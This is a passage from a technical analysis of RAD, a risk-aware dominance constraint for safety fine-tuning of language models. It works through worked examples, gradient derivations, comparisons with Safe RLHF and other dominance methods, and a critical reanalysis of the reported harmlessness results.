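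Under the linear, power and exponential weights with $\lambda = 3$, the candidate passes, but its risk falls by less than the 10 points that $\kappa$ is meant to ensure. With the steeper exponential weights, it passes even though the exponential risk, the measure the developer chose, rises from 7.92 to 11.69.

This happens whenever the weights put between a third and a half of the total on the worst tenth. If less than a third is on the worst tenth, the candidate's risk falls. If more than half is, the improvement gap drops below 10 and the candidate fails the constraint.

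The candidate fails the constraint under CVaR weights at 0.9 because the nine outcomes that improved get no weight. But improvements can still outweigh deteriorations within the worst tenth. Suppose another policy has a cost of −20 for 95% of its responses and 50 for the other 5%. Compared with the reference policy, half of the worst tenth goes from 20 to −20 and the other half from 20 to 50. CVaR gives each half a weight of 0.5, so the improvement gap is $0.5 \times 40 = 20$ and the deterioration gap is $0.5 \times 30 = 15$.

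This policy meets the constraint with twice the required gap. Its CVaR falls only from 20 to 15, while the average cost of its worst 5% of responses rises from 20 to 50. If those responses had an average cost of 70, the CVaR would be 25, and at 2,000 it would be 990. The improvement gap would stay at 20.

A plain limit on CVaR has part of this weakness, since it also lets some tail responses get worse if others improve. But CVaR includes the responses that get worse, so a large enough increase in their cost will break the limit, while the improvement gap leaves them out.

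### Whether the deterioration gap vanishes in training

Chittepu and colleagues state the condition in their corollary and expect training to satisfy it. They write that, in practice, the improvement gap grows during training while the deterioration gap shrinks, typically to near zero by convergence. If so, the examples above describe policies that the constraint allows but training does not produce.

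This expectation is plausible because the responses with the highest costs are usually answers to plainly dangerous requests, and a model that learns to refuse such requests lowers the top of its cost distribution first. The KL penalty also discourages the policy from producing new kinds of harmful answer. Ji and colleagues saw the whole distribution move toward lower cost after ordinary Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost. So if such shifts are typical, they are no reason to prefer RAD's constraint.

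The published results do not settle the question, because the tables report only the improvement gap minus the deterioration gap, which by Proposition 2 equals the change in spectral risk. A difference of 14 could come from gaps of 14 and 0 or, as for the candidate, from gaps of 18 and 4. Reporting the two gaps separately would answer the question without new experiments, because computing the difference already requires both cost distributions.

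The claim is also harder to interpret because RAD starts training from the reference policy, the supervised fine-tuned model. Both gaps are therefore exactly zero before the first update, and the deterioration gap can shrink only after it has grown. (Finite-sample estimates of the gaps would start slightly above zero, because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly.)

The constraint also does little to restore safety at levels where the trained policy has become worse. Before RAD smooths the integral for training, small changes at those levels have no effect on the improvement gap. Any pull back toward safety there has to come from the smoothing, the KL penalty, or the way updates to one kind of response also change others.

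The tail can get worse even when the deterioration gap is near zero. Suppose the reference policy's costs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, and training lowers the mean to −14 but raises the standard deviation to 30. The unweighted improvement gap is 14.4, and the deterioration gap is under 0.4, less than 3% as large. The trained policy is worse only at the highest 8% of levels, but its CVaR at 0.99 rises from 53 to 66.

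### Comparison with a plain limit on risk

Proposition 2 also allows a direct comparison between RAD and Safe RLHF. Suppose that Safe RLHF requires the average cost to be at least $\kappa$ below the reference policy's, so that $\tau = \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{ref}}] - \kappa$. For any policy that meets this limit,

$$G^+ = \big(\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{ref}}] - \mathbb{E}[C_\theta]\big) + G^- \ge \kappa + G^- \ge \kappa.$$

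Every policy that satisfies the matched limit on average cost therefore also satisfies RAD's unweighted constraint, but a policy can satisfy RAD's constraint and still exceed the limit. In the running example, the matched limit is −8. If the candidate's tenth outcome had a cost of 160 instead of 60, the candidate's average cost would be −2, which violates Safe RLHF's limit. Its improvement gap would still be 18, so it would satisfy RAD's constraint.

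Chittepu and colleagues matched the two thresholds in this way when they set their baseline's limit to −10, treating the reference policy's average cost as 0. As far as that approximation holds, the unweighted RAD constraint allowed every policy the baseline's constraint allowed, plus some that were more harmful on average.

The same argument works for any spectrum. A policy that satisfies

$$\rho_w(C_\theta) \le \rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa$$

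also satisfies RAD's constraint with weights $w$. When the deterioration gap is zero, the two constraints are identical, and when it is positive, RAD's is the weaker one. At no point does taking the positive part make the constraint stricter.

RAD can add a choice of weights to Safe RLHF. The CVaR-weighted version rejects the candidate, which the limit on the average accepts. But a plain limit on CVaR gives more of this protection. With the threshold matched at $20 - 10 = 10$, it rejects both the candidate, whose CVaR is 60, and the split-tail policy, whose CVaR is 15.

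The positive part has a further drawback that involves random mixtures of policies. Suppose that a reference policy has a cost of −40 for a quarter of its responses, 0 for half and 40 for the last quarter. Compare two alternatives:

| | Cost −40 | Cost 0 | Cost 40 | Average cost | Improvement gap | Deterioration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
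| Constant policy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Extreme policy | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both alternatives meet RAD's constraint at $\kappa = 10$, although neither lowers the average cost and the extreme policy doubles the share of responses at 40. If a developer flips a coin for each prompt to choose between them, the cost distribution is the same as the reference policy's, and the improvement gap is zero. Two acceptable policies can therefore combine into an unacceptable one, which cannot happen with a limit on the average or with a true dominance constraint. This makes the problem non-convex even in the response probabilities, so optimizing with a multiplier may miss the best acceptable policy.

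### Limiting the deterioration gap

To enforce dominance, a developer would limit the other gap, requiring $G^- \le \delta$ with equal weights. At $\delta = 0$, this constraint is exactly first-order dominance. The candidate would fail at any $\delta$ below 4.

An earlier method for language models, presented in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), works on this side of the comparison. It trains a model so that the responses annotators chose dominate the ones they rejected. The loss function penalizes the levels at which this order fails, and training pushes that penalty toward zero. The method compares log-probability ratios between the trained model and the reference model, so this is not a limit on harm. RAD borrows a mathematical identity that makes the integral easier to optimize and applies it to the opposite gap.

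Melnyk and colleagues also explain that the deterioration gap measured by such a penalty is the Wasserstein-1 distance from the trained policy's cost distribution to the nearest one that satisfies the order. This distance is the average amount by which costs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The nearest acceptable distribution is found by lowering the trained policy's quantiles to the reference policy's wherever they are higher and leaving the rest unchanged. For the candidate, this means lowering the tenth outcome from 60 to 20, which moves a tenth of the distribution by 40 and gives a distance of 4.

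They compare this penalty with two others. One counts the share of levels that violate the order and ignores the size of the violations. They warn that this could lead to risky policies when full dominance cannot be achieved. The other squares each violation. Squaring tends to leave many small violations in place because the penalty is very flat near zero, so Melnyk and colleagues add a margin. Squaring has some appeal for safety. If the worst thousandth of responses rises in cost by 1,000, the ordinary deterioration gap grows by only 1, but the squared version grows by 1,000.

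A limit on the deterioration gap bounds every spectral measure at once. For any spectrum $v$,

$$\rho_v(C_\theta) - \rho_v(C_{\text{ref}}) \le \int_0^1 v(q)\big(Q_\theta(q) - Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+\,dq \le \delta \cdot \max_q v(q).$$

CVaR at level $\alpha$ has a maximum weight of $1/(1-\alpha)$, so it can rise by at most $\delta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the average cost of the worst tenth of responses can rise by at most 1 point, but the average cost of the worst thousandth can rise by 100. The allowance $\delta$ has to be very small if the developer cares about very rare responses.

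The limit $G^-_w \le \delta$ is not sufficient alone, because a trained policy that is just as unsafe as the reference policy satisfies it. RAD's threshold, $G^+_w \ge \kappa$, addresses this by requiring training to change something. Using both conditions would guarantee that the chosen spectral risk falls by at least $\kappa - \delta$. A developer could also replace the threshold with the plain limit $\rho_w(C_\theta) \le \rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa$ and keep the limit on $G^-_w$ with equal weights. The equal weights would cap the average deterioration across all levels, but not the rise at any single level.

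A stricter constraint would lower the benchmark itself, for example by requiring every quantile to be at least 10 points below the reference policy's. This may be impossible for any useful model, particularly at levels where the reference policy already refuses. Dentcheva and Yi (2025), in *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport*, study such cases in general and mention radiation therapy as an application where the ideal benchmark may be unattainable. They add to the objective a penalty proportional to the distance between the outcome and the nearest distribution that dominates the benchmark. If some decision meets the benchmark, the penalty can enforce the constraint exactly. If none does, the solution balances the objective against the remaining distance.

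Dentcheva and Yi concentrate on second-order dominance, for which they derive explicit formulas for the distance. For costs, the distance can be written as

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha < 1}\; (1-\alpha)\,\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C_\theta) - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C_{\text{ref}})\big)_+.$$

Any acceptable distribution must remove at least this much excess cost from the tail, and removing this much in the right places is enough. The candidate's distance is again 4. The flatter policy from the earlier comparison has nine costs of 1 and one of 10. Its first-order deterioration gap is 0.9, but its second-order distance is zero because its CVaR is no higher than the reference policy's at any level. The second-order limit therefore suits a developer who is mainly worried about rare catastrophes.

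### In what sense the guarantee is universal

Chittepu and colleagues describe weighted dominance as a universal mechanism for controlling spectral risk measures. It is universal in the sense that Proposition 2 holds for every spectrum. A developer can use the weights of any spectral measure in the constraint, and if the deterioration gap is zero, that measure falls by at least $\kappa$. The proposition holds even for nonnegative weights that decrease with cost, since its proof never uses the condition that makes a measure spectral.

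A single trained model can meet RAD's constraint and still be less safe than the reference policy under some spectral measures. The candidate meets the unweighted constraint and lowers the mean by 14, but raises CVaR at 0.9 by 40. To control all spectral measures together, the trained policy must be at least as safe as the reference policy at second order, a condition Dentcheva and Yi describe as a continuum of inequalities on CVaR. First-order dominance is also sufficient, but RAD's constraint imposes neither order.

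Even under full dominance, a margin of $\kappa$ in one measure does not guarantee the same margin in another. Suppose that training lowers the nine ordinary outcomes from 0 to −20 and leaves the tenth at 20. The trained policy is safer than the reference policy at first order and its mean falls by 18, but its CVaR at 0.9 does not change. The guaranteed fall in the second measure depends on how its weights compare with those of the first. Under full dominance, an unweighted gap of 10 guarantees a fall of about 1.6 in the exponential measure with $\lambda = 3$, because the smallest exponential weight is 0.157. Full dominance also ensures that a gap of 10 under CVaR weights at 0.9 lowers the mean by at least 1.

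*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem but shows what a stronger form of universality requires. It trains a policy for users who disagree about what is good. Each user's ranking of the outputs is known, but the strength of their preferences is not. A new policy dominates the initial one for a user if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. To keep this true for all users, the method moves probability from one output to another only when every user ranks the second at least as high.

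Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves to a goal, using two rankers. One ranker wants the robot to avoid certain regions, and the other does not care. The table gives the change in each ranker's reward, in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. For the dominance columns, they drew 100 samples from the new policy and 100 from the initial one and found how many could be paired so that the ranker preferred the new sample.

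| Method | Reward, ranker 1 | Reward, ranker 2 | Dominance, ranker 1 | Dominance, ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward model | +0.843 | −0.404 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play preference optimization | +1.800 | −0.223 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| Dominance method | +0.620 | +0.438 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

The self-play method improved average reward the most, by 1.772 compared with 1.090 for the dominance method, but it made the second ranker worse off. Guaranteeing an improvement for everyone reduced the average gain. This was one small robot task, and the trained policy, at 98.8%, only approximated the guarantee.

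The pairing test would also suit RAD, because all responses can be ranked by cost. One could sort equal numbers of responses from the two policies by cost, pair them by rank, and count the pairs in which the trained policy's cost is higher. The fraction of such pairs would estimate the share of levels that got worse. For the candidate, that fraction would be 10%, and the average cost increase over those pairs would be 40.

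## How the dominance objective is optimized

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but a quantile describes all the responses together. Chittepu and colleagues use the chain rule to get a score for each response. They calculate how the improvement gap changes with each of the policy's quantiles, and how each quantile changes with the probabilities of individual responses. The product of the two is a bonus for low cost, which an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can add to each response's reward.

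### One training step

Each RAD training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes two responses to every prompt in the batch.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, and $\tilde r$ denotes the result.
3. The GPUs pool their costs, so that the quantiles come from a larger sample.
4. The algorithm finds the policy's cost quantiles $q_1 \le \dots \le q_N$ at $N$ fixed levels, and the reference policy's quantiles at the same levels. Each quantile is a "particle" that represents a share $1/N$ of the responses.
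5. It computes the improvement gap and how much the gap would change if each of the policy's quantiles moved slightly.
6. It turns these sensitivities into a bonus $b(c)$ for a response of cost $c$ and adds $\lambda\, b(c)$ to $\tilde r$.
7. It updates the policy toward responses with higher totals.
8. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ if the gap is below $\kappa = 10$ and lowers it if the gap is above.

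The reference policy never changes, so a developer could compute its quantiles once, before training.

The gap cannot be negative, so a single update can raise $\lambda$ by at most 10 times the step size, while a very large gap can lower it much faster. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) describes the opposite problem when the limit is on one quantile. Early in training the quantile may be several times its limit, so $\lambda$ rises sharply, then falls so slowly that the policy stays too cautious for a long time. The paper's method slows the rises and speeds up the falls, whereas RAD's multiplier already falls more easily than it rises.

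### From the gap to a bonus

With equal weights, the gap computed from the particles is

$$G^+ \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(q_i^{\text{ref}} - q_i\big)_+.$$

If $q_i$ is below the reference policy's quantile, lowering it by one point raises the gap by $1/N$. If $q_i$ is above it, a small change has no effect.

The next step is to find how $q_i$ responds to the model's parameters $\theta$. By definition, a fixed share of responses has a cost of at most $q_i$. Differentiating this condition gives a standard formula, which *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) uses for returns:

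$$\nabla_\theta q_i = -\frac{\nabla_\theta F_\theta(q_i)}{f_\theta(q_i)}.$$

$F_\theta(q_i)$ is the share of responses whose cost is at most $q_i$, and $f_\theta(q_i)$ is the density of costs at that point. If training raises the share of responses below $q_i$, the quantile moves down, and it moves further where the density is low.

REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, supplies the numerator. It uses the fact that the gradient of an expected score equals the expected value of the score times the gradient of the log-probability. The score here is 1 if the response costs at most $q_i$ and 0 otherwise:

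$$\nabla_\theta F_\theta(q_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(c(x,y) \le q_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The density in the denominator is unknown, and Chittepu and colleagues leave it out. Combining the remaining pieces gives the bonus and the policy gradient:

$$b(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\frac{\partial G^+}{\partial q_i}\right)\mathbf{1}(c \le q_i), \qquad \nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tilde r + \lambda\, b(c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

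A response's bonus is $1/N$ times the number of quantiles that are at or above the response's cost and at which the policy is safer than the reference. Fewer quantiles qualify as the cost rises, so the bonus is a decreasing step function of cost.

An invented example with four quantiles can be worked by hand:

| Level | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's cost | −5 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
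| Trained policy's cost | −15 | −10 | 2 | 30 |
| Improvement | 10 | 10 | 4 | none (worse by 10) |
| Contribution to the bonus | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The improvement gap is $(10 + 10 + 4)/4 = 6$. This is below 10, so $\lambda$ rises. The bonus is as follows:

| Cost of the response | Bonus |
|---|---|
| −15 or lower | 0.75 |
| Above −15, up to −10 | 0.50 |
| Above −10, up to 2 | 0.25 |
| Above 2 | 0 |

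Suppose $\lambda$ is 4 and one prompt has a cautious response with a reward of 1 and a cost of −12, and a harmful one with a reward of 2.5 and a cost of 25. The cautious response scores $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$ and the harmful one scores 2.5, so the bonus reverses their ranking by reward. But if the two responses had costs of 3 and 40, neither would receive a bonus, and their ranking would depend only on reward.

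When the constraint weights some quantile levels more than others, each term in the sum is multiplied by a weight. The main text of the RAD paper gives this weight as $w(\alpha_i)$, evaluated at the quantile level $\alpha_i$. The appendix gives it as $w(q_i)$, evaluated at the cost itself, which is almost certainly a notation error. Taken literally, the appendix's formula would give a quantile with a cost of −20 a weight of −40 under the linear spectrum, and the algorithm would reward the policy for making that cost worse.

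### Two responses instead of a critic

REINFORCE alone gives noisy updates. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each score, so that only responses that score better than expected become more likely. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline is independent of the response being scored, a condition that *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) states in its derivation.

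Chittepu and colleagues use the leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), which Wouter Kool and co-authors proposed in 2019. For $k$ responses to the same prompt with total scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the adjusted score is

$$A_j = s_j - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{l \ne j} s_l.$$

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) treats the scores and baselines as constants when differentiating. With $k = 2$, each response's baseline is the other's score. Subtracting the baseline gives $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ for the cautious response above and $-0.5$ for the harmful one.

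The independence condition holds only approximately in RAD, because a response's cost affects the batch quantiles, which in turn affect the bonus of the response used as its baseline. This dependence weakens as more costs are pooled.

Because of the baseline, the bonus also affects an update only when the two responses to a prompt fall on different steps. If the policy gives two very harmful answers to a dangerous question, neither receives a bonus, so the bonus has no effect on the update. The policy learns to avoid such answers from batches in which one of the two is safer.

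Safe RLHF uses PPO, which gets its baseline from a critic network. RLOO treats a whole response as a single action and needs no critic. According to *Aligning to What?* (2025), RLOO requires two fewer models in memory than PPO. Chittepu and colleagues trained RAD with RLOO on two NVIDIA A100 GPUs but needed four for Safe RLHF, and they attribute the difference to the critic. This reduction doesn't depend on the dominance objective, so Safe RLHF could also get it by switching to RLOO.

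Replacing PPO also makes RAD harder to compare with Safe RLHF, because some of the difference between their models could come from the change of algorithm. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate when both optimized the same kind of learned reward.

RAD's code builds on the public Safe RLHF repository and keeps its other settings, including the KL coefficient of 0.1. The smoothed VaR weighting is a Gaussian curve centred on level 0.9 with a bandwidth of 0.1. If the bandwidth is a standard deviation, levels 0.8 and 1 each get about 61% of the peak weight, so the "VaR" variant covers much of the upper tail. The list of settings doesn't include a value for $N$, which determines how far into the tail the highest particle reaches.

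### Optimal transport and sorted samples

In the example, comparing two sorted lists was enough to find the gap and its sensitivities. Chittepu and colleagues use a longer method, optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, given a penalty for moving a unit of probability from $x$ to $y$. In RAD, $x$ is a cost of the trained policy, $y$ is a cost of the reference policy, and the penalty is $(y-x)_+$. A transport plan is a table $P_{ij}$ that shows how much of the policy's particle $i$ goes to the reference particle $j$.

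The smallest possible total penalty equals the improvement gap. This follows from a general theorem that, in one dimension, if the penalty is a convex function of the difference between $x$ and $y$, the plan that minimizes the total penalty matches the smallest value with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

Matching the costs in sorted order minimizes the total penalty when the penalty is a convex function of the difference $y - x$. Suppose the policy's costs are −10 and 2 and the reference policy's costs are 0 and 6. Matching them in order gives differences of 10 and 4, with penalties of 10 and 4, for a total of 14. Crossing the pairs gives differences of −2 and 16, with penalties of 0 and 16, for a total of 16. The differences have the same sum in both cases, but crossing spreads them further apart, which can never lower the total for a convex penalty.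 Any plan with crossed pairs can therefore be uncrossed, pair by pair, until it is in sorted order, without raising the total.

Chittepu and colleagues then add entropic regularization, which favours plans that divide each particle among several partners:

$$\min_{P}\; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(y_j - x_i)_+ \;-\; \chi H(P), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

The best plan now has the form $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$, where $K_{ij} = \exp\!\big(-(y_j-x_i)_+/\chi\big)$. Sinkhorn iterations find the factors $u$ and $v$ by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the table until each row and each column sums to $1/N$. As $\chi$ approaches zero, the regularized objective approaches the original gap. RAD sets $\chi$ to 0.01.

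The regularization smooths how particles are matched, but not the penalty $(y-x)_+$ for each matched pair. Chittepu and colleagues justify this step by saying that it makes a non-smooth objective smooth in the particles' positions, which is only partly true. With one particle on each side, there is only one possible plan and its entropy is constant, so the regularized objective still has a kink at $x = y$.

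RAD does not seem to need the smoothing. It never differentiates through the sampled text, so it needs only $N$ sensitivities from this calculation, and sorting gives them directly. Each sensitivity is $-w(\alpha_i)/N$ where the policy is safer and 0 where it is not. In the four-quantile example, the regularized calculation at $\chi = 0.01$ gives the same answer to about 40 decimal places. Sorting also takes roughly $N \log N$ operations, while every Sinkhorn iteration goes through a table with $N^2$ entries.

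Setting $\chi = 0.01$ also creates a numerical problem. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-z}$ to zero when $z$ is above about 745, so any transport cost above 7.45 produces a zero in $K$. The first particle in the example has transport costs of 10, 15, 21 and 35, so its whole row would be zero and the rescaling would divide by zero. The code presumably works with logarithms or shrinks the costs first. If it shrinks them, the smoothing is wider than 0.01 in the original cost units.

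Optimal transport would be more useful if a developer scored different kinds of harm separately. Responses with several scores have no single sorted order, but an optimal transport plan still exists.

### The earlier method behind the formulation

RAD takes the transport formulation from Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), the method in which Melnyk and colleagues make chosen responses dominate rejected ones. AOT scores each response by $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the reward implied by the policy itself in DPO-style training. In its unpaired version, the algorithm takes a batch of chosen responses and a batch of rejected ones, which may answer different prompts. It sorts the scores in each batch into $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ for the chosen responses and $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$ for the rejected ones, and minimizes

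$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)})\big).$$

The paired version applies the same loss to the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, computed for each prompt. It trains the policy so that the distribution of these ratios dominates the corresponding distribution under the reference policy. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) treats both versions as one problem, in which a one-dimensional transport cost relaxes the dominance condition.

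In AOT, the responses come from a fixed dataset and training changes their scores, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient while holding the sorted order fixed. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the bias of this gradient vanishes as the sample grows, if the scores are bounded and have densities. In RAD, each response has a fixed cost and training changes only how often the policy produces it, so RAD needs the quantile gradient, which depends on an unknown density.

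Melnyk and colleagues also compared ordinary sorting with a smoothed version. They trained Merlinite-7B and used Llama-3-70B to judge it on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. In the unpaired version, ordinary sorting scored 49.2 and smoothed sorting 48.4. In the paired version, ordinary sorting scored 43.8 and smoothed sorting 44.3. Neither was consistently better, which is further evidence that RAD may not need its smoothing.

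With GPT-4 as the judge, AOT reached 31.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 27.4% for DPO and 17.1% for the original model. These scores measure helpfulness. Melnyk and colleagues also trained on BeaverTails but evaluated the result on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, so their experiments do not show whether a dominance objective reduces harm.

### What the missing density changes

Chittepu and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for leaving out the density. In that earlier method the constraint involves a single quantile. The density is a positive number, so dividing by it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and the multiplier can make up for the length. (Li and colleagues print the numerator with the opposite sign, which would penalize low-cost episodes. The RAD paper has the correct sign.)

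The argument fails when several quantiles are involved, because each has its own density. For example, the inter-quantile range, one of nine measures of spread in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025), is the difference between two quantiles, and omitting their densities generally changes the direction of its gradient. RAD adds up $N$ quantile gradients, so it has the same problem.

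The effect is easiest to see when the policy is safer at every level and the weights are equal. The improvement gap is then just the fall in average cost, so the exact bonus must be a constant minus the cost, as in Safe RLHF. Without the density, and with many quantile levels, the bonus becomes

$$b(c) = 1 - F_\theta(c),$$

the share of responses that cost more. RAD therefore penalizes a response's rank instead of its cost. If the worst response in a batch has a cost of 2,000, it loses no more than it would at 60, as long as it is the worst in both cases.

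RAD leaves out the exact gradient's factor of one over the cost density at each quantile level, which weakens the pressure to lower costs in the tail, where costs are sparse. If costs are normally distributed, this factor is about 15 times as large at level 0.99 as at the median, and about 118 times as large at level 0.999. The exponential spectrum with a parameter of 3 restores only part of this, since its weight at level 0.99 is about 4.3 times its weight at the median. For normally distributed costs, RAD with that spectrum puts less pressure on levels above about 0.95, relative to the median, than Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost does.

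Using ranks prevents a single extreme score from dominating an update and makes errors in the cost model's scale matter less. But RAD measures its constraint in cost units while it updates the policy by rank. The multiplier can correct the overall strength of the penalty, but not how the penalty is divided between moderate and extreme harm.

A developer could avoid the approximation without estimating any density. Adding up over costs instead of quantile levels cancels it:

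$$b_{\text{exact}}(c) = \int_c^\infty w\big(F_\theta(t)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\big(\text{the policy is safer at level } F_\theta(t)\big)\,dt.$$

The pooled costs already provide an estimate of $F_\theta$. But the update would be noisier, because a few very high costs would again have a large influence.

### Levels that have become worse

The other weakness appears in the last column of the four-quantile example, where the policy is worse than the reference and the contribution to the bonus is zero. This follows from the RAD paper's formulas, not from an experiment.

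Entropic regularization could in principle give such levels a gradient, but at $\chi = 0.01$ it gives them practically none. Suppose the policy has quantiles of 10 and 12 and the reference policy has 0 and 20, so the policy is worse at the lower level and better at the upper one. The regularized plan gives the lower level a contribution of about $2 \times 10^{-44}$, compared with 0.13 at $\chi = 1$ and a full contribution of 0.5. If one of the policy's quantiles is higher than every quantile of the reference policy, its contribution is exactly zero for any $\chi$, because the transport cost of moving it to any of them is zero. This applies to the top quantile in the four-quantile example, which has a cost of 30.

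Training can still reduce the probability of the worst responses. In the example, a response with a cost of 40 scores lower than one with a cost of −20, so training shifts the policy toward the safe answer when one is available. But the bonus cannot reward a mildly harmful answer more than a much worse one when both are above the last improved quantile.

CVaR weights make this more serious because they count only the levels above 0.9. If the policy became worse than the reference policy at all of those levels, every response would have a bonus of almost zero, and the rising multiplier would have little effect. Sampling noise makes this less likely near the start of training, because some quantiles will look better than the reference policy's by chance. Chittepu and colleagues' CVaR models ended up well below the reference policy on the weighted measure, so their runs did not get stuck in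 this way.

AOT's logistic loss would avoid the problem. When applied to costs, it gives each level a pull proportional to $\sigma\big(\beta(q_i - q_i^{\text{ref}})\big)$, where $\beta$ now sets the steepness of the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the four levels in the example would have relative pulls of 0.27, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.73, so the level that got worse would have the strongest pull. A response with a cost of 3 would then earn a higher bonus than one with a cost of 40.

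## What the dominance experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues trained RAD with seven different weightings on a small language model and compared the results with Safe RLHF. The CVaR weighting did best on the main test, cutting the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3% and lowering the average cost of the worst tenth of responses. Two other weightings produced fewer safe responses on average than Safe RLHF, and many of the remaining differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. RAD also uses a different training algorithm from the baseline, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from the dominance constraint.

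### How the comparison worked

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, to get the reference policy. They trained one reward model and one cost model on BeaverTails and used both for every method. They required RAD to reach an improvement gap of 10 and Safe RLHF to keep its average cost at or below −10. For each method, they trained three models with different random seeds, and the ± figures below are standard deviations across the three.

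All the models answered the prompts in the BeaverTails test set. The cost model then classified each response as safe or unsafe, and the reward model scored its helpfulness. This classification only makes sense if a cost of zero separates safe from unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues write that they trained the cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which alone would leave the zero arbitrary. But they also write that they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which uses safety labels, so they probably used the labels too.

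### Safe responses

The cost model classified 55% of the reference policy's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The table gives the results for RAD. In the two difference columns, a positive number means the RAD model had a lower cost than Safe RLHF. The weighted difference uses the weights that the model trained on.

| Weighting | Safe responses (%) | Difference in average cost | Difference in weighted cost | Weighted improvement, relative to Safe RLHF's |
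|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 97 ± 0 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 | 168% |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1 | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 | 118% |
| Power | 96 ± 1 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 | 108% |
| Wang | 96 ± 0 | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 | 107% |
| Linear | 94 ± 3 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 | 100% |
| Uniform | 92 ± 5 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | 106% |
| VaR | 88 ± 10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 | 86% |

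Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD models consistently produce a higher share of safe responses than both baselines. This holds for the CVaR, exponential, power and Wang models. The uniform and VaR models do not beat both baselines, and the linear model's one-point advantage is smaller than its spread.

The spread between runs matters because a developer usually deploys one trained model, not the average of three. Safe RLHF's share of safe responses hardly varied between runs. The three VaR runs averaged 88% safe responses with a standard deviation of 10 points, so at least one of them must have given unsafe responses about 17% of the time or more. By the same reasoning, at least one uniform run gave unsafe responses about 10% of the time or more.

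### What the cost differences mean

The differences in cost are hard to interpret because they do not seem to be in points of cost. Safe RLHF's average cost is reported as 138.51 lower than the reference policy's, which was about 0. If that figure were in points of cost, Safe RLHF's average would be near −138, but its limit was only −10, and the multiplier would have relaxed the penalty long before the cost fell that far. The reported weighting is unnormalized, so Chittepu and colleagues may have added up the differences over many quantile levels without dividing by the number of levels.

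Improvements measured under different weights are not comparable either. The Wang model improved on the reference policy by 432.69 and the CVaR model by 139.83, each on its own measure, but most of that gap arises because the printed Wang weights add up to more than they should.

Ratios within one weighting avoid this problem because any constant factor cancels. The CVaR model's weighted cost was 139.83 below the reference policy's and 56.61 below Safe RLHF's, so Safe RLHF's was about 83.22 below the reference policy's. The CVaR model's improvement on the reference policy was therefore 168% of Safe RLHF's. The last column of the table gives this ratio for the other weightings too. The gain over Safe RLHF is large for CVaR, moderate for the exponential weights, and little or nothing for the rest.

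With three runs, a difference must be about 2.5 standard deviations from zero to pass a t-test at the usual 5% level. Among the weighted differences, only the CVaR difference is that large. The exponential and Wang differences are about two standard deviations from zero, and the others are about one or less.

The same subtraction gives Safe RLHF's improvement over the reference policy under each set of weights. The CVaR, linear, power and exponential formulas are normalized, so their results should be on the same scale as the average.

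| Weights | Safe RLHF's improvement over the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Equal (average cost) | 138.5 |
| Linear | 136.1 |
| Power | 125.0 |
| Exponential | 123.3 |
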